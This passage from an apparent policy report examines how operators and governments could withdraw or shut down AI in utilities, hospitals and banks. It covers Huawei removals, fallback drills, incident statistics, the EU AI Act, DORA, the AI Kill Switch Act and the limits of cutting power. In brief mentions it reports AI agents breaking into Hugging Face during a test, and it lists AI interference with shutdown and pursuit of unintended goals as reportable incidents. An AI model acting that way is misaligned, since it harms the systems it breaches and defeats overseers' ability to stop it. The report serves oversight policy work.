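The approved cost was 2.7 times the first estimate, and the full funding arrived more than four years after the programme began. Each company was supposed to finish within a year of receiving its first payment. Many could not because of shortages of money, equipment and installation crews, so the FCC granted six-month extensions. In 2024 about 40% of the companies told the FCC that they could not finish without more funding, and some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. The FCC was still granting extensions in 2025.

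Funding 40% of a removal eliminates less than 40% of the risk. Suppose a rural company has 100 masts and enough money to replace the equipment on 40. If it replaces those 40, it has to maintain two kinds of equipment, train staff on both and keep buying parts for the kind it is supposed to remove. It may be more sensible for the company to wait until it can pay for the whole job, so underfunded deadlines are easy to miss.

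In January 2020, Britain decided to limit Huawei's share of the less sensitive parts of its newest networks to 35%. BT, the largest operator, estimated that this would cost it £500 million. In July 2020, after US sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips, the government ordered operators to stop buying its 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government expected its decisions to cost up to £2 billion in total and to delay 5G by two to three years.

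The government also set an earlier deadline for the core of the network, which directs calls and data and is the most sensitive part. It postponed this deadline from January to December 2023 after operators warned that the pandemic and supply problems had delayed their work, and that rushing could cause outages. BT missed the new deadline, although it said more than 99% of its core traffic no longer passed through Huawei equipment. The 2027 deadline is now about a year away.

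The rules are looser for full-fibre broadband, where operators may keep some of their Huawei equipment. In 2020 the government could identify only one other supplier able to provide such equipment on the necessary scale. An immediate ban would have made operators dependent on that supplier instead of Huawei, and might have left them waiting for deliveries.

Both programmes let operators keep the old equipment running until its replacement worked, so most customers had no interruption. Operators would not have that option if an AI were too dangerous to keep using. The removals also took far longer than the Pentagon needed to move most of its classified work off Claude, largely because operators had to buy new hardware and have it installed on masts. Removing an AI built into pumps or meters would be more like removing Huawei equipment than like moving work off Claude.

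### Analogue backups and days without the internet

Ukraine's recovery from the 2015 attack persuaded some American politicians that old equipment could be an advantage. In 2016 Senators Angus King and Jim Risch introduced a bill to study whether utilities could protect the most important parts of the grid with analogue devices and manual controls, since nobody can reprogram a mechanical switch remotely. Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of a defence act. It created a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories and authorised $10 million for it.

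The same law led to a national strategy, which the Department of Energy published in 2022. The strategy is broader than the original idea. It encourages engineers to design equipment so that a digital failure cannot cause the worst physical damage, whether through a manual control or other means. The broader approach is sensible because analogue equipment has drawbacks. A hand-operated switch is useless without a person to operate it, and it sends no information to a distant control room.

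A more recent proposal costs less and could start sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) is a volunteer project to help small operators of essential services, such as rural water utilities, that cannot afford much cybersecurity. It began on 3 September 2026, runs until 10 December and has yet to publish its findings. One of its suggestions is a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which an operator's staff keep the service going by hand.

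Such a drill would have shown staff at most of Hydro's plants that they could not read their own order books. But staff can postpone maintenance, billing and sleep for a day, which they could not do for Hydro's six to eight weeks or the months of manual work in Ukraine. An operator could make the drill harder by starting it without notice on a Sunday, when any weekly printout is at its oldest, and by having a second shift take over.

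### What each operator had kept

Recovery depended heavily on what people still had when the technology failed.

| Case | Still available | Missing | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Breakers that worked by hand, and crews to operate them | Control computers that staff could trust | 3 to 6 hours for power, months for normal operation |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Separate backups, retired workers, a few printed orders | Order books, and manual controls on some machines | 6 to 8 weeks without normal computers |
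| North America, 2003 | Telephones and a few direct readings | Any sign that the alarms had stopped | Hours to 4 days for power in the US |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A corrected file and technicians | A way to repair crashed computers remotely | 6 days for 97% of sensors |
| US flights, 2026 | Some radar and radio | Capacity for new departures | Nearly 5 hours |
| Huawei, from 2020 | The old equipment, still running | Money and replacement equipment | Years, mostly without interruption |

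Hydro offers the fairest comparison because the same attack hit plants that had kept different fallbacks. Its hydroelectric stations escaped because Norwegian rules required their systems to be separate from the company's network. Its divisions also make different products, so their results are not directly comparable. Extruded Solutions shapes metal to each customer's order and needs its order book more than a smelter does. But Lichtervelde, a plant in that division, ran almost normally while others struggled, which suggests that its printed orders made much of the difference.

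Nobody at Hydro had planned that fallback. The binder existed because one manager distrusted computers, and Ukraine could operate its substations by hand more because its grid was old than because it had prepared for an attack. Companies tend to remove such leftovers when they modernise because they look wasteful in normal operation. Before installing AI, an operator could list them and decide which to keep.

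These cases are a biased sample of technology failures. Governments investigate disasters on the scale of 2003, but rarely investigate losses that customers never notice. The SANS analysis of Ukraine mentions many occasions when utilities temporarily lost their control computers without any outage. Successful recoveries also attract attention, and the people who carried them out often tell the story, while a company that recovered badly would have less reason to talk to journalists. Hydro's managers gave most of the published account of its recovery, and Briggs wrote for Microsoft, whose engineers had helped.

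Hospitals are a useful case because researchers have collected accounts from staff as well as managers. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review that also draws on social media, describes what can go wrong in that time. At a hospital in Dax, France, staff cancelled operations because they could not confirm that surgical instruments were sterile without the computer that tracked them. Elsewhere, staff lost track of patients when bed-monitoring systems failed, and reported that broken pagers and door locks had prevented life-saving care. The social media reports are hard to verify, but they describe failures that a manual plan could easily overlook, since few people would think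 of a door lock as part of a hospital's computer system.

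## Laws and official documents: who can order a withdrawal and who must keep a fallback

Britain and the United States removed Huawei's equipment under rules that specified which companies had to act and by when. By contrast, most laws on AI do not say who may halt a system that is causing harm, and almost none require the hospital or utility that uses it to be able to work without it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

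Perez studied how often anyone stops an AI that is causing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 and set aside 80 to develop the method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400 by what had stopped the AI, if anything, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements, mostly by rules fixed in advance, and dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

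In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the AI while it was doing harm. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the AI in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped the AI in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the AI but did not. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technical means was missing.

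| Incidents | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All 632 incidents | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| AI agents only | 5 | 30 | 14% |

American courts used software called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. In cases involving vehicles, robots and other agents, the problem was usually that nobody had built a way to stop the system in time. If infrastructure resembles those cases, a law that lets an official order a stop will achieve little unless operators also have to build the means to carry it out.

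The 80% figure for incidents without a stop is partly due to how the database is compiled. It lists things that went wrong, so a utility that quietly switched off a faulty AI before it did any damage would probably not appear. Some of the coding is also unreliable. The two models agreed 80% of the time on what had stopped the AI, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and found that 5 needed correcting.

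The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, authority would be missing in about 41% of the 632 incidents rather than 80%. The results for physical harm and agents depend less on the rule, but they are based on only 64 and 35 incidents. Of the 51 physical cases with a technical gap, 18 involved chatbots, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, which are only roughly comparable to waterworks.

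The study also counts stops rather than withdrawals. It does not record whether the service continued after the AI stopped.

### Seven binding laws out of forty instruments

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI or to be able to stop one: the EU AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean act cover halting an AI system that is already running. The other four cover suspending a service or its use. California's law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling.

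Korea's older act gives the broadest power. The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no institution coordinates it. A utility might also argue that it had good cause to refuse because the shutdown would cut off a city's water.

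The survey leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, that cover existing activities in which AI is now used. An electricity regulator may already be able to order a company to disconnect dangerous equipment, whether or not the equipment contains AI, but the survey would not count that power. It is therefore better evidence about AI law than about a government's full authority over electricity companies.

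Perez also compared the AI laws with American rules on continuity for hospitals, power grids and banks. These rules cover emergency operations and recovery, but none of them, and none of the forty AI instruments, requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. A grid company can meet a recovery rule with a plan for restoring its computers, including the AI, but that plan doesn't help if the company has to remove the AI.

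### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI that only forecasts demand would probably fall outside this category, even if a utility relied on it every day.

The company that supplies a high-risk system must build it so that a person can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. If the organisation using the system has reason to think it is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the organisation must suspend it. National authorities can order a supplier to withdraw or recall a dangerous system within 15 working days at most. A recall can include disabling copies already in use, but no authority can press the stop button itself. The European Commission can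 require the provider of a large general-purpose model, the kind many products are built on, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act is much weaker on fallback. It requires high-risk systems to be robust, which "may" be achieved through redundancy, and this "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. A supplier can therefore comply by other means. The provision also applies to the AI system itself, so it does not oblige a water utility to keep a crew that can run the pumps.

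This combination gives operators a reason not to check whether their AI is dangerous. A utility with no fallback must still suspend its AI once it has reason to think the AI is dangerous, and its customers may then lose their water. Not checking is safer for the utility, though not for anyone else. A utility with a working fallback has much less to fear from checking.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Shelby reports that EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include critical infrastructure, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In July the agreement still needed formal adoption. On that timetable, European utilities would get 16 more months before they must be able to interrupt these systems.

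### Exit plans in finance

Financial firms already have stronger obligations. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and similar firms. According to Shelby, an AI that supports a financial service counts as one of these systems.

Article 28 of DORA requires a firm to have an exit strategy for every outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the work to another provider or bring it in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. The contract must also include a transition period during which the provider continues the service.

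Of the laws discussed here, DORA's exit rule comes closest to requiring that a firm be able to withdraw an AI. But a bank can comply by switching from one company's model to another's, which would not help if a fault affected both. The rule also covers only outside providers, so a bank that built its own model would have to rely on DORA's more general continuity rules. And a transition period is useful only if the provider can keep the service running. In June 2026 Anthropic could not have kept Fable running for its European customers, even if their contracts required it, because the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign users.

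British rules focus on the service rather than the contract. Since 2025, firms have had to show that they can keep important services within their impact tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The cause of the disruption does not matter, so the rule applies to the loss of an AI system just as it does to a flooded office. It is now hard for a bank to argue, as it might have before June 2026, that losing a leading model overnight and going without it for 19 days is implausible.

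Britain has also tried to deal with many firms depending on the same supplier. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Rules published by the regulators in November 2024 require designated companies to test their resilience, report serious incidents and prepare for an orderly end to their services, including a transfer to another supplier where possible. Shelby notes that commentators expect the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers.

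This regime applies only to finance. If water utilities rely on the same model as the banks, no one has to check how withdrawing it would affect the water supply.

### Guidance for industrial equipment

Operators of physical equipment mostly have advice rather than rules. The main document is the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies. It recommends that operators be able to turn off a product's AI features, build in human oversight and failsafes, and include AI failures in their incident response plans. An operator that followed all of this would be better prepared for a withdrawal than one that only complied with the EU AI Act.

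No operator has to follow this guidance, though a regulator could change that. If New York's Public Service Commission, for example, included the guidance among the frameworks it uses in its AI inquiry, utilities in the state that had no failsafe would have to explain why.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed U.S. proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, if the company operating the system offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a new model during its first year, when it has no previous earnings, although the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions annually.

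Companies covered by the bill would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from behaviour nobody intended, interference with a shutdown, and an AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. After such an incident, the Secretary could order the company to take any of the four actions, in proportion to the danger. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

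In writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider graduated measures for a credible risk of an incident. The mildest are slowing the system down or limiting access to it. Stronger ones are disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it or shutting it down. Another is moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version.

This is one of the few mentions of fallback in any AI bill, but it is weak. The Secretary would have to consider requiring a backup but could decide against it. Any requirement would fall on AI companies, which can offer customers an older model but cannot run their pumps. The bill would not require utilities to keep a fallback of their own.

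The bill also requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar provision for developers. The federal bill's section on emergency orders does not repeat this requirement, although that is when a hospital would most need someone to ask who depends on the AI. After receiving an order, the AI company would have to tell its users, "to the extent practicable", how the order might affect them, but the bill sets no minimum notice.

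Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured tests and the attack began during one. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January.

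### Britain's proposed powers

According to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, some members of Britain's House of Lords have called on the government to introduce similar emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported in September that the proposed switch could, in an extreme case, turn off a whole data centre. The objection in Kelly's headline is that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. A British minister could shut down a data centre in Britain, but many British organisations use models that run abroad under another government's control.

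A separate government proposal comes closer to a power to order a withdrawal. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments, published by the government in August, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They would let a minister, on national security grounds, order companies in energy, water, transport, health and data centres to stop buying from a supplier, restrict their use of its products, or disable or remove those already installed. The order would go to the operator, the party able to bring in a fallback.

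The government adapted these powers from the ones it used against Huawei but removed some of the safeguards. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, and they could forbid the operator to discuss the order. This secrecy could make a withdrawal harder. A water company forbidden to discuss an order to remove an AI from its pumps could not tell neighbouring companies why it needed to borrow their staff, and those companies might be running the same AI without knowing that the government considered it dangerous.

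The government added to the bill again on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Consultation and detailed rules are to follow.

### Why officials could not simply cut the power

If an AI company refused to act, a government might try to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do this quickly.

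In their example, a moderately dangerous AI is running on known equipment. A developer licensed the model to a mid-sized firm, which adapted it and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The licence controls what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no way to switch off the adapted version. If the firm does not act, the owner of the data centre could, but the owner may refuse or be impossible to reach. A court could order the owner to shut the AI down, but that takes time. In a worse emergency, officials might simply disregard these legal obstacles.

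Officials could instead try to cut the data centre off from the internet. They would have to reach every company that carries its traffic, and the laws they might use are untested or unsuited. Cutting the electricity raises other legal uncertainties, and the data centre's backup power might keep the AI running anyway.

Colgan and colleagues therefore regard the courts as the realistic route when private firms do not act voluntarily, and a power cut as a weak last resort. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism because it would give the Secretary of Homeland Security authority over AI companies but, as Perez notes, does not cover the servers, processors or power supply.

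These obstacles matter less to an operator that wants to stop using an AI. A hospital can disconnect from a model without a court order, even if the model keeps running elsewhere. But it then needs a way to treat patients without the model, and a faster legal process for shutting the model down would not provide one.

### A duty to maintain minimum service

Perez would make minimum service a legal duty that hospitals, banks and utilities owe to the people they serve. Separate rules for each sector would set the level of service, since an hour without AI has different consequences for a bank than for a hospital. The authority that can order an AI to stop would also need a fallback, so that it would not depend on the system it was trying to shut down.

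Perez's proposal is short and omits much that would determine whether it worked. It does not say how long the minimum service must last, how operators should prove they can deliver it, or who pays. If operators could meet the duty with a written plan, it would produce more of the fictional fallbacks that Shelby describes. Lawmakers could fill the gaps with measures from other fields, such as British finance's impact tolerances, the compulsory tests in black-start rules and US bank regulators' power to reject a plan.

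Cost is the most obvious objection, especially for small operators. Suppose a standby crew costs $600,000 a year. A utility with 500,000 customers would pay $1.20 per customer, while one with 3,000 would pay $200. Small utilities could share a crew, as long as they did not all lose the same model at once. A fairer rule might exempt any operator whose service would still meet its minimum without the AI. Many small utilities would probably qualify if they kept their manual controls.

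Others fear that governments would abuse the power to shut AI down. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that a clause added to the British bill in October would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The June order against Anthropic is a better reason for concern, because in that case a government used its power. That government has not published the order and disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

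An official acting in good faith can also stop the wrong system, or the right one for too long. Perez would require each emergency order to give reasons, specify the activity it covers, limit the disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. The order would also have to state the conditions for switching the AI back on. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for restarting. It gives the AI company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and the Secretary five days to answer, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer, the request fails, but the company can still go to a federal appeals court.

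Even if the Secretary agreed that the order was a mistake, customers could therefore be without the AI for a week. The bill lets only the company that received the order appeal, so a hospital that lost its AI could not use that procedure, and the bill offers it no compensation. Better appeal rights would shorten some wrongful stops, but a hospital would still have to care for its patients without the AI until the appeal succeeded. A duty of minimum service would reduce the harm from a mistaken order and make officials less afraid to issue a justified one.
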